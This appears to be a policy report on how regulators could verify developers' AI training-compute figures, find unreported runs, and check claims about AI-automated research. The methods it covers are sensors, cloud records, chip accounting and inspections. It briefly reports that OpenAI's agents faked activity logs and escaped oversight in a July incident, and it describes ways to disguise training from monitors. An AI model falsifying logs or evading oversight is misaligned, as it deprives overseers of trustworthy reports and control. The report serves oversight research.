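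A regulator can calculate an upper limit on the run's compute from billing data alone. At peak speed, 50,000 chips could perform 2.59 × 10^26 FLOP in 60 days, so the run can't have been larger than that unless the company also had chips elsewhere. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. Using the chips' measured activity instead of their theoretical speed makes the calculation more precise.

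An upper limit is more useful for showing that a company stayed below a threshold than for proving that it underreported. A developer that rented 1,000 of these chips for 60 days, and had no others, can't have used more than 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold. In the example, the limit is 29 times the documented figure, but the company might say it used the difference for failed experiments or serving users. To check this, the regulator would need to know which chips were training a model, and when.

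Cloud companies could try to identify large training runs with a classifier, a program that sorts workloads by their patterns of activity. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that were 95 percent accurate on a research dataset of more than 3,000 workloads. They doubt that classifiers would be as accurate in commercial data centers, partly because researchers generated most of the test workloads themselves on a few kinds of machines. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. If ten of 1,000 workloads are large training runs, a program that is wrong 5 percent of the time will wrongly flag about 50 of the others.

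Checking a developer's figures against its cloud company's billing records is fairly easy technically, since the records already exist, but harder legally. Article 91 gives the Commission power over developers but not over the cloud companies they use, and Erben and colleagues note that around 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary arrangement in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm its figures. An honest developer would have little reason to refuse, so a refusal would give the AI Office a reason to look more closely.

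Checking a report against a cloud company's records depends on the company being independent of the developer. Google trains its models in its own data centers, so the equivalent records are its own internal documents. A regulator could still use sales records from utilities and chip suppliers, which also help find runs that nobody reported. Otherwise, the regulator would have to take measurements itself.

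### Sensors in the data center

When a model answers questions, the chips only have to process text, but during training they also have to adjust the model's weights, which changes the pattern of power use, memory use and traffic between chips.

In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Four studies have since supplied some figures. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to tell training from other work. It uses nine measurements that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, read once a second. The measurements reveal nothing about a model's weights or data, which should make companies more willing to share them.

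But the readings pass through software that the data center's operator controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. An inspector who owned such a probe wouldn't have to trust the operator's software.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained the program only on the declared work. It raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of hidden training. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had described this idea. An inspector would review the code while recording the chips' power use, then keep the recording as a signature of approved work.

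The fourth study, which supplied the power figures for the energy calculation, simulates a single meter for a whole data center. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with this cycle.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Undisguised training | Disguised or hidden training |
|---|---|---|---|
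| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 43–87% detection of the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detection for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip | 100% of five-second samples flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected, with a median delay of 3 seconds |
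| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms | At least 87% detection over a day, 0.1% false alarms |

The results are promising, partly because disguising a run makes training less efficient. The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In the simulation study, the most effective disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train a model equally well, so a company hiding a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars might have to pay for it two or three times over. Rahman and Tajdari also found that training spread over several chips was easier to recognize, with detection rates of at least 99.6 percent. That should help with frontier runs, which use tens of thousands of chips, although their largest test used eight.

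Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 50,000 chips would receive about 5,700 false alarms an hour. The true rate could well be higher, because the chip was idle for nearly all of the test. The model generated text for only 28 minutes, which is too short to rule out six false alarms an hour per chip. Inspectors would have to monitor a sample of chips or combine many signals before acting.

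Kimpson's method also relies on an honest and complete recording of the declared work. If the recording is faulty, the monitor may miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with work that should set it off. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared so, as in nuclear inspections, it is a reason to investigate rather than proof that anyone broke a rule.

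For a declared run, these sensors would mainly help to lower the upper limit from the billing records, since none of them counts FLOP. If they showed that only half of the example company's chip-hours went into training, the limit would fall from 2.59 × 10^26 to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Measuring network bandwidth would also help. Scher and Thiergart point out that a group of chips with too little bandwidth to the outside can't take part in a large training run, and they consider measuring it one of the most practical checks if governments need one soon.

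No regulator has a clear right to install such equipment. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act don't mention sensors in data centers, and no current American rule applies the Defense Production Act's inspection power to AI. For now, inspectors would need the company's consent.

### Re-running part of the computation

Sensors can show that chips were training something, but not that they were training the declared model for the declared number of steps. Inspectors can check this by repeating some of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes re-running randomly chosen parts of a company's program and comparing the results with the company's records.

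Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original and wouldn't show whether the report is accurate. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs that start from different random weights produce different models, and both are valid. Short segments are easier to check. If the company has saved the weights at the start of a segment and the order of the training data, inspectors can rerun a few steps and should get the same result, apart from small rounding differences. *OVIG* (2026) describes a procedure in which the company must commit to a record of the entire run before anyone selects the segments, so it can't prepare those segments specially.

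A small sample goes a long way. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and inspectors re-run *k* of them, their chance of catching at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 10 percent of the segments are false, re-running 30 gives inspectors a 96 percent chance of finding one. If only 1 percent are false, they need to re-run about 300 for a 95 percent chance. These numbers hardly depend on the length of the run. The 60-day run in the example contains 86,400 one-minute segments, and re-running 30 of them would take about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the same efficiency, a cluster of 500 chips could do this in 50 hours.

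Re-running segments of the training confirms that the reported work took place, but a company that understates its compute has left some work out of its report. Re-running can expose the omission only if the records run unbroken from the initial random weights to the finished model. Any missing training would then appear as a sudden change in the weights that no ordinary training step could produce. Baker and colleagues also recommend tests that need little compute on every segment, because a random sample can easily miss a rare inconsistency.

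Inspectors could use a similar method if the company said that its remaining chips had been serving users. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows how they could recalculate a random sample of a model's outputs exactly. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough, however many outputs the company produced. If the outputs matched, the inspectors could subtract the work of serving users from the upper limit on how much training the company could have done.

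The drawback is that the company would have to reveal its weights, code and training data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Inspectors would also need a secure place to work with them. Article 92 can give the AI Office access to source code, but the AI Act doesn't require developers to save the intermediate weights needed for re-running. These methods are still research prototypes, and OVIG is designed for customers who pay another company to train a model, not for regulators.

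### Logs kept by the chips

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed building record-keeping into the chips. Each chip would log its activity, including occasional snapshots of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would read the logs regularly, and governments would monitor the supply of chips. Erben and colleagues think such a system could be highly effective against understated reports and undeclared runs. But the technology isn't available yet, and a comprehensive system would need governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world to cooperate.

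NVIDIA's H100 chip already counts the operations it performs, but NVIDIA designed the counters for finding software faults and didn't protect them against tampering. One proposed design would add 10,000 small security circuits to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

Time is a bigger problem. Ansari rates 20 hardware measures on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. Regulators could already use cloud records, rough power monitoring and, if the operator cooperates, workload classifiers. Counting FLOP securely on the chip still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the work had begun in April 2026, secure counters would be widespread between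 late 2031 and 2034. Ansari would accept chips that reveal tampering, even if they can't prevent it. That standard is similar to the one nuclear inspectors use, and is much easier to meet than making tampering impossible.

### A consortium and a test data center

IFP considers none of the verification technologies mature and estimates that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on them. It thinks domestic rules may be enforceable without new technology, because a government can threaten its own companies with legal action. Countries can't rely on that threat against one another, so IFP argues that an international agreement using today's tools would probably require large-scale inspections or closing data centers.

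To speed up the work, IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and the AI industry. The consortium would decide what governments and companies need to verify and by when, fund research teams, and give them hardware to experiment on. Hardware is a major bottleneck because a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions.

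The consortium would also run competitions, some with prizes for well-defined problems such as recognizing workloads from telemetry. In a more ambitious contest, each team would receive a small cluster and make mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. This would address a weakness of the sensor studies, in which the same researchers designed both the disguises and the detectors. However, the clusters would use less than 1 megawatt, and the run in the example draws about 55 megawatts.

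IFP therefore also wants the consortium to coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data center, to test whether the tools can work together on frontier models at a reasonable cost. Specialists from the intelligence agencies would look for ways to evade the tools. Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would support longer-term work. DARPA's predecessor did similar work in Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban.

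One objection is that the companies would help design the equipment that monitors them. IFP responds that the government lacks the necessary expertise and that the tools must fit the companies' actual hardware. Those are good reasons to involve the companies, but weaker reasons to let them share the leadership. CAISI would need enough engineers of its own to tell whether a company is rejecting a tool because it doesn't work or because it reveals too much. IFP recommends that CAISI receive at least $84 million a year, and that budget would also have to cover all its other duties.

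## How could a regulator find a training run that nobody reported?

When a run goes unreported, a regulator has no figure to check and doesn't know which company to question. It has to work out who has enough chips for a large run, and then find out how those chips have been used. Independent technical checks are lacking for undisclosed runs, as Ansari found they are for reported figures. The regulator's main advantage is the size of the run. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs thousands of chips and many megawatts of power, so chip suppliers, utilities and neighbors will all know something about the site.

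US and EU regulators would look for different things because their laws differ. No American law requires notice of an individual run, so a state would look for a company that had passed 10^26 FLOP and ignored the duties that follow, such as publishing a framework. The EU's duties apply to models on its market, so Erben and colleagues describe its task as identifying everyone with large-scale computing infrastructure and making sure that none of them has put a model on the EU market without telling the authorities.

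### How many sites could host the run?

Each chip in the earlier examples sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A newer chip, roughly comparable to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, might have a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and draw 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. At the same 40 percent utilization, the run would take about 1.2 million chip-days.

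| Length of run | Chips from the earlier example | Power | Newer chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 106 MW | 39,000 | 77 MW |
| 60 days | 48,000 | 53 MW | 19,000 | 39 MW |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 18 MW | 6,400 | 13 MW |
| 365 days | 7,900 | 9 MW | 3,200 | 6 MW |

A developer could do the same training run at a site a third the size by taking six months instead of two. Competitors would release better models in the meantime, but a company that wants to avoid attention might accept that.

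At least one site could finish the run in a month as early as 2024. Erben and colleagues cite a news report that xAI's supercomputer was going online with 100,000 NVIDIA chips, which would finish the run in about 29 days if they matched the chips in the example. No complete public list of such sites exists. Epoch AI's public dataset of large AI data centers, which draws on satellite images, permits and company statements, covers only some of them.

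Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, which suggests that roughly a few dozen sites could host the two-month run. This is only a rough guess because one site can train several models, while other sites of the same size only serve users. Considerably more sites must be able to host a six-month run.

Either number will grow quickly. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months, or grows twelvefold in three years. If the number of capable sites grew at the same rate, it would rise from 30 to about 360 in that time.

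### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

If a developer rents its chips, a regulator could find an unreported run through the cloud company that bills for them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must do to prevent money laundering. Cloud companies would convert the chip-hours they bill into operations, keep a running total for each customer and carry out full checks before the customer reached a threshold.

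The cloud company's checks begin earlier if it assumes higher utilization. Suppose it starts checking a customer at half of 10^26 FLOP. If it assumes chips always run at peak speed, a customer with 50,000 of the example chips reaches that point after 11.6 days. If it assumes 40 percent utilization, the customer reaches it after 29 days, halfway through the run. Assuming peak speed gives more warning, but the company would also check customers whose real use is much smaller.

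The cloud company would then collect and verify the customer's registration, its directors, the purpose of the computing and the identity of anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it. The cloud company would also watch for changes, such as a customer that said it was serving users but whose activity began to look like training.

The government would hear only about customers that matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggest criteria such as ties to a country of concern, unclear funding and a request for far more compute than the leading models need. These criteria are sensible for finding a foreign military's front company, but they would miss an established American developer that trained an ordinary frontier model and reported nothing. To find that developer, the regulator would need the names of all customers above the threshold, or a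 right to search the cloud companies' records.

Customers could also mislead a cloud provider about what they are doing. This can be hard to detect, because some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data, and heavy computing use can come from either training a model or running one for users. Egan and Heim suggest starting with what the provider knows from the order itself, including the type of cluster and how its chips are networked.

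A customer could also divide its work among several providers. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some people similarly split their payments to stay below the threshold, and Congress made the practice a crime. Cloud companies could catch a divided run by comparing customer lists, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what the law allows.

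The largest gap is companies that own their chips, because no cloud provider can identify them. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could monitor and record their own internal use under the same scheme, but a company that intended to hide a run would then be responsible for recording it.

The banking rules also show that a reporting duty achieves little without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. The mature system cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A scheme for AI should cost far less, because it would cover a small number of customers at a few well-resourced companies.

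Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers that used their machines to train highly capable models, and to report the training to the Commerce Department. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The rule would have missed any training run by an American company. Ansari calls the order a functional precedent for customer identification, but that overstates what it achieved, since the rule was never completed.

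In January 2026, Commerce began to consider, case by case, applications to sell chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. An applicant must describe the buyer's customer-identification procedures and list any intended remote users in certain countries, including China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Commerce therefore gets some customer names before the chips are shipped, but only for these sales.

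### Keeping track of clusters and chips

A regulator could instead start with the hardware and map large clusters, recording their sizes and owners. Erben and colleagues think this is feasible because few organizations have enough chips and the clusters are geographically concentrated. Some owners also disclose their hardware. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips, enough for seven of the 50,000-chip runs at once if it used them for nothing else.

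Public announcements won't reveal an owner that wants to stay hidden. A rule requiring owners to register clusters, such as the one in Executive Order 14110, gives the regulator a list and makes any unregistered cluster suspicious. Erben and colleagues would also require chip sellers to disclose large transactions, so the regulator could compare what owners registered with what they bought.

Full chip accounting would extend this comparison from the factory to the data center. The manufacturer would report the chips it sold and each buyer would report where it installed them. Owners would also report chips that they resold, moved or scrapped. For any period:

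chips unaccounted for = chips sold − chips confirmed in place − chips confirmed as scrapped or in storage

Even a small gap in chip sales records could hide a large training run. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million of the example chips and the regulator can account for 97 percent of them. The missing 30,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days. Most of them might be in warehouses or missing because of paperwork errors, and thousands of small buyers might have the rest. But sales records alone couldn't rule out a hidden cluster, so the regulator would have to look for a site with enough power to run one.

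Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips instead of every one. If 5 percent of the chips registered at a site had been moved elsewhere, checking the serial numbers of 60 chosen at random from the register would give a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one was missing.

A regulator could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. The test can show that a chip sold to a buyer in one region isn't on another continent, but it can't identify the building or reveal what the chip is computing.

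The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require similar location checks for advanced chips that American companies export. The bill aims to prevent smuggling, so it wouldn't give a regulator the locations of chips inside the United States. IFP recommends that the Commerce Department keep its ability to monitor sales of American chips and that Congress close gaps in the chip controls.

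This kind of accounting relies on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari warns that this concentration is starting to decline, and that the more ambitious hardware measures may take about as long to develop as the concentration lasts. Records of past sales would remain useful but cover a shrinking share of the world's computing power.

### Satellites, heat and electricity

Large data centers are hard to hide from above. Satellite images can show construction, cooling equipment and grid connections, and infrared sensors can detect the heat. Ansari thinks power monitoring could be used now for coarse detection. Training BLOOM, an earlier language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. The 50,000-chip run would use about 1.3 million a day, roughly 370 times as much.

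These methods locate data centers, most of which are not hosting unreported training runs. A site that draws 55 megawatts might be training a model, serving users, storing files or simulating the climate. An AI data center that has never trained a model looks much the same from space as one that has. The regulator would have to combine the images with ownership and sales records, then ask the operator for an explanation or send inspectors with the kinds of sensors used to check declared runs.

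Public records can narrow the search, since data centers need permits for construction, power and backup generators. Some of that information may disappear in the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *The EPA wants to make data centre pollution disclosure optional*, reports that a proposed Environmental Protection Agency rule would make it voluntary to publicly disclose minor sources of air pollution, including the diesel generators around data centers. In Europe, by contrast, a proposal described in DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers* could add information about individual sites. A regulator would also need each site's total energy use, because an efficiency ratio gives little indication of the site's size.

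Governments can collect evidence abroad without anyone's permission. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop such methods for monitoring AI compute, but Erben and colleagues think unilateral monitoring may be best kept as a last resort, for high-risk companies that authorities already suspect of persistent false reporting. That restriction limits intrusion, but it makes the method much less useful for finding a company that nobody suspects.

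### Working backward from a released model

A developer that hides its training may still want to sell the model. If the model performs as well as others trained with 10^26 FLOP but the developer hasn't notified the AI Office, the office can ask why. Erben and colleagues suggest using test scores this way to look for undeclared runs as well as to check declared ones.

The estimates are rough, so the method works best for models well above a threshold. Scores that imply 10^26 FLOP would be good evidence that a model had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25, but scores that imply 1.5 × 10^25 would be weak evidence.

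The AI Office doesn't always need a precise count, because the Commission can designate a model on other grounds. But the method can only reveal a run after the developer releases the model.

### The American rule on remote access

The closest thing to a detection system now in force is an American export control with a different purpose. For years, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy certain American chips could rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to Commerce Department opinions from 2009 and 2014, which held that selling computing power over a network didn't count as exporting the machines.

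Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the gap on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Data centers that already served such companies must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers use to suggest products.

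Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. Those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so any covered company trying to complete a frontier run within a few months would be far above the threshold.

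The rule is harder to avoid because Commerce adds together data centers that are networked to work as one, and because the license requirement also applies if a data center begins serving a covered customer after the chips arrive.

The rule requires data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly, including their direct and indirect ownership, but it doesn't create a general duty to report training runs. Its reporting condition applies to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American companies can receive chips in those countries without a license if certain reports are filed. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file the reports. A data-center operator would have to report only if it did one of those things.

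Commerce should learn from license applications which foreign data centers serve large Chinese customers, but not what those customers train. The rule gives it no information about American companies using their own data centers at home. The rule could change, because Commerce is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing of advanced chips. Commerce never enforced that plan, which would have given the government more information about where chips went.

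Congress has considered writing the restriction into law. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Like the Commerce rule, the bill aims to control who can use American chips from abroad and would not require developers to report their training runs.

### Runs in other countries and across several sites

Most data centers and chip sellers are outside Europe, as Erben and colleagues point out, so the AI Office can't simply order a foreign utility or cloud company to hand over its records. It can, however, act against a developer that sells a model in the EU, wherever the training took place. The United States is much better placed to track the hardware, because most of the large cloud companies and chip designers are based there, but its laws don't require anyone to use that advantage to find unreported runs.

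Developers could avoid oversight by moving to the country where it is weakest. An international body for computing could prevent this, but only if the countries with large data centers took part. Egan and Heim point to a similar body, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries established in 1989 to set common standards against money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with weak safeguards, and its members apply extra checks to customers from those countries.

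Spreading a run over several sites weakens some methods more than others. If the 60-day run were split equally among ten sites, each would need about 4,800 of the example chips and 5 megawatts, which would attract little attention in satellite images or utility records. Programs that recognize training from its activity also become less accurate when several providers share the work, as Ansari notes. But the sites still have to exchange large amounts of data, and someone has to buy or rent all 48,000 chips. Sales and ownership records can therefore connect sites that look unrelated.

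More efficient training is harder to deal with because it leaves fewer chips to find. If efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, then three years from now a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP models by running only 1,200 of the newer chips for 60 days on 2.4 megawatts. Thousands of organizations might be able to obtain that much computing, and a regulator that lowered its threshold to keep covering equally capable models would have to watch all of them. The largest runs should remain easier to find, as long as developers keep making them bigger.

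## How could a regulator check what a company says about its research?

A regulator could check a company's claims about its research against code records, compute records and what its employees say. Nearly all of this evidence comes from inside the company, so it is easier to distort than a utility's meter readings or a chipmaker's sales records. US and EU law don't yet require companies to report figures on AI research automation, so for now a regulator would mostly be checking voluntary statements.

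### Small experiments on shared chips

A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, but many of the experiments leading up to it need very few. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Around half of the innovations required less computing capacity than eight NVIDIA H100 chips provide, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. The 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples could do that much work in 50 seconds. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

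Research becomes more visible as it gets closer to use. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a company has to retest the promising ones with more compute. A regulator might notice these larger tests, but the tests wouldn't show whether a person or an AI system had the idea.

Companies also use the same chips for customers and for research. Whether a model is fixing a customer's website or the company's own training code, it is doing inference, the computation a finished model performs when it runs. Sensors that distinguish training from inference can't tell these two jobs apart, so the regulator would have to know who sent the request or read the request itself.

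### Records of code and compute

Software teams normally keep a history of every change to their code, including who submitted it, who approved it and when. To check a company's claim that experts review all changes to its training software, a regulator could draw 300 changes at random and see how long each approval took. If reviewers approved 240 of them within a minute of receiving them, the claim would be literally true, but the reviewers could hardly have read the code in those changes. The history is less reliable for showing who wrote the code, because an engineer who pastes in a model's work appears as its author.

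Scher suggests requiring companies to keep meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and to hand over selected records on request. Companies would probably accept this more readily than resident auditors, but the records would be weaker evidence. A cryptographically signed ledger would stop a company from altering past entries, but not from entering false information. AI agents can also falsify records, as OpenAI's agents did in the July incident when they faked parts of their activity logs.

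Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how much of their internal inference goes to models doing sensitive work such as AI research, averaged over the month before publication. A regulator could partly check the split between customer use and research from outside by using customers' bills. If a company billed its customers for 10^13 tokens in a month, and its model needs 10^12 FLOP per token, serving them took about 10^25 FLOP. If the company attributed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to customers, it would have to explain the other 2 × 10^25. The difference could come from free users or from research mislabeled as customer use.

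A state can also demand records by suing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed after the July incident, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that the company ignored or missed signs for weeks that its agents had escaped. The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so California didn't need an AI reporting law to challenge what a company said about its research. The allegations remain unproven, and such lawsuits usually come after the damage.

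### Sudden jumps in ability

If a company's models suddenly improve much faster than its resources can explain, the company may have automated more research than it admits. Scher proposes that outside evaluators look for such unexplained gains under an international halt to frontier research, when any clear improvement would be suspicious. Under a reporting duty, the regulator would first have to work out how much improvement to expect.

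Suppose a company triples its training compute over nine months, and efficiency doubles in that time, as it has in the past. Its new model should perform as if trained with six times the compute of the old one. If it performs as if trained with 20 times as much, a factor of 3.3 remains unexplained. But compute estimates from test scores are so rough that even this gap is weak evidence. The unexplained gain could also come from a person's idea.

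Evaluators face two further problems: they need access to models the company hasn't released, and advanced models can increasingly detect tests. Scher concludes that evaluation results can only show where to investigate further.

### When compute rises and staff numbers don't

The best use of these records may be to compare them with one another. Suppose a company reports that AI does 15 percent of its research work, the same as a year earlier. Its accounts show that inference for research has risen fivefold, from 100 units to 500, while the research staff has stayed at 1,000. The same people are using far more AI, which looks like automation that the company hasn't reported. Before calling the report false, the regulator would have to rule out several innocent explanations:

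- The extra inference may have gone into generating training data, practice attempts during reinforcement learning, or safety tests.
- A newer model may need more compute per token, or may reason for longer before it answers, so that the same tasks cost more.
- The company may have moved another department's use into the research account, or replaced a rival's model with its own.
- Agents may have wasted compute by repeating failed attempts.
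- Contractors may have joined the research teams without appearing in the staff count.

The regulator could settle much of this from the company's records. Suppose generating data and running safety tests took 20 units of compute last year and 150 this year. That leaves 80 and 350 units for tasks that researchers gave to AI, a rise of 4.4 times. If the new model uses 1.5 times as much compute per token and twice as many tokens per task, each task uses three times as much compute, so the number of tasks has risen by only about 46 percent. The company's figure might be slightly out of date, but the regulator would have no good reason to call it false.

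If the cost of a task hadn't changed, the same staff would be giving AI 4.4 times as many tasks. The regulator should then examine the code history and ask researchers which jobs they no longer do themselves. Even clear signs of automation wouldn't prove that the company had lied, because it might count only work that AI finishes without human involvement. The regulator would have to recalculate the 15 percent figure using the company's stated method, which is a good reason to require companies to disclose the method along with the number.

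### Interviews and government staff

Researchers know things that records leave out, such as whether they choose their experiments or just approve what a model suggests. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, and Scher would give AI inspectors a similar right. Scher also proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the company is complying. American law already requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Signed statements are easy to collect, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent cheat.

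IFP wants to place CAISI staff inside the frontier companies, where they could follow major research projects, internal use of models and attitudes to risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors check compliance with federal rules, while the CAISI staff would mainly keep the government informed.

Outsiders working inside a company can find problems that don't appear in documents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

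The staffing looks manageable, too. IFP has recommended that CAISI employ 184 people. Placing five residents at each of the seven leading American companies that IFP names would take 35 people, about a fifth of that staff. CAISI would have to guard against residents who became too friendly with their hosts or hoped to work for them later. It would also need strict rules to protect each company's secrets from its rivals, particularly if staff moved between companies. No American law currently gives CAISI a right to such access, so it would depend on the companies' consent.

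### AI inspectors

Companies might accept closer inspection if no person saw their secrets. IFP describes an AI inspector, a trusted system that would read sensitive files and give only the minimum answer, such as whether the company had broken an agreement. It would then erase its memory. In principle, it could read every code change, which a team of human inspectors could not.

A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but 20 of them can distinguish between about a million possibilities (2^20), so the company would want to limit the number of questions.

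The idea remains a proposal. Scher describes a similar system for reviewing code and names two problems. Inspectors would have to confirm that every required review took place, and that the reviewing model was competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the inspection. An inspector also can't judge files that the company withholds. Because frontier developers build the most capable models, one of them might have to supply the system that inspects it or its competitors.

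### Verifying a ban on research

Scher's June 2026 paper examines how governments could verify a ban on some AI research, which is harder than checking reports. The ban would be part of an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped write a draft of such an agreement in 2025. The paper lists 28 possible measures without deciding which research to ban, and the prospects for verification differ greatly between activities.

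| Research activity | Main ways to check it | What could escape | Cost to privacy and science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs that use new methods | Automated review of training code on monitored clusters | Training in secret data centers | Developers must submit all their training code |
| Research done by AI models | Software that screens prompts and outputs; lists of approved models | Models on unmonitored chips; disguised requests | Software reads users' conversations |
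| Research by people at known companies | Code review, resident auditors, monitoring of work devices | Work on personal devices | Heavy workplace surveillance, perhaps in secure rooms |
| Improvements to training data | Logging and review of the data | Improvements that are hard to define or detect | Reviewers see proprietary data |
| Design of better AI chips | Cooperation from chip factories and makers of design software | Designs from companies that don't cooperate | Outsiders see confidential designs |
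| Small secret experiments | Whistleblowers, intelligence, search warrants | Clusters too small to find | Searches and spying, with a risk of abuse |

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. As long as research needs rare human experts as well as chips, governments can watch the experts, who probably number in the tens of thousands. If AI can someday do the research alone, a hidden project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to detect covert projects, but prefers automated review of code and inference for known companies. Such review could protect privacy by sending only suspicious cases to a person.

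Some of these measures would affect scientists outside the large companies. Those doing high-risk research might have to register their plans in advance, submit results before publication and stop sharing code openly. Clinical trials already need advance approval, but that process is slow, and regulators can't easily predict where research will lead. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the system for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and is uncertain how easy verification would be.

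A ban needs stronger verification than a reporting duty because a single hidden project can defeat it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments in a month. An inspector could examine about 280 at random and estimate the share designed by AI to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. But the inspector would have to examine 950 to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single banned experiment. Neither sample would include an experiment that the company ran elsewhere and left off the list.

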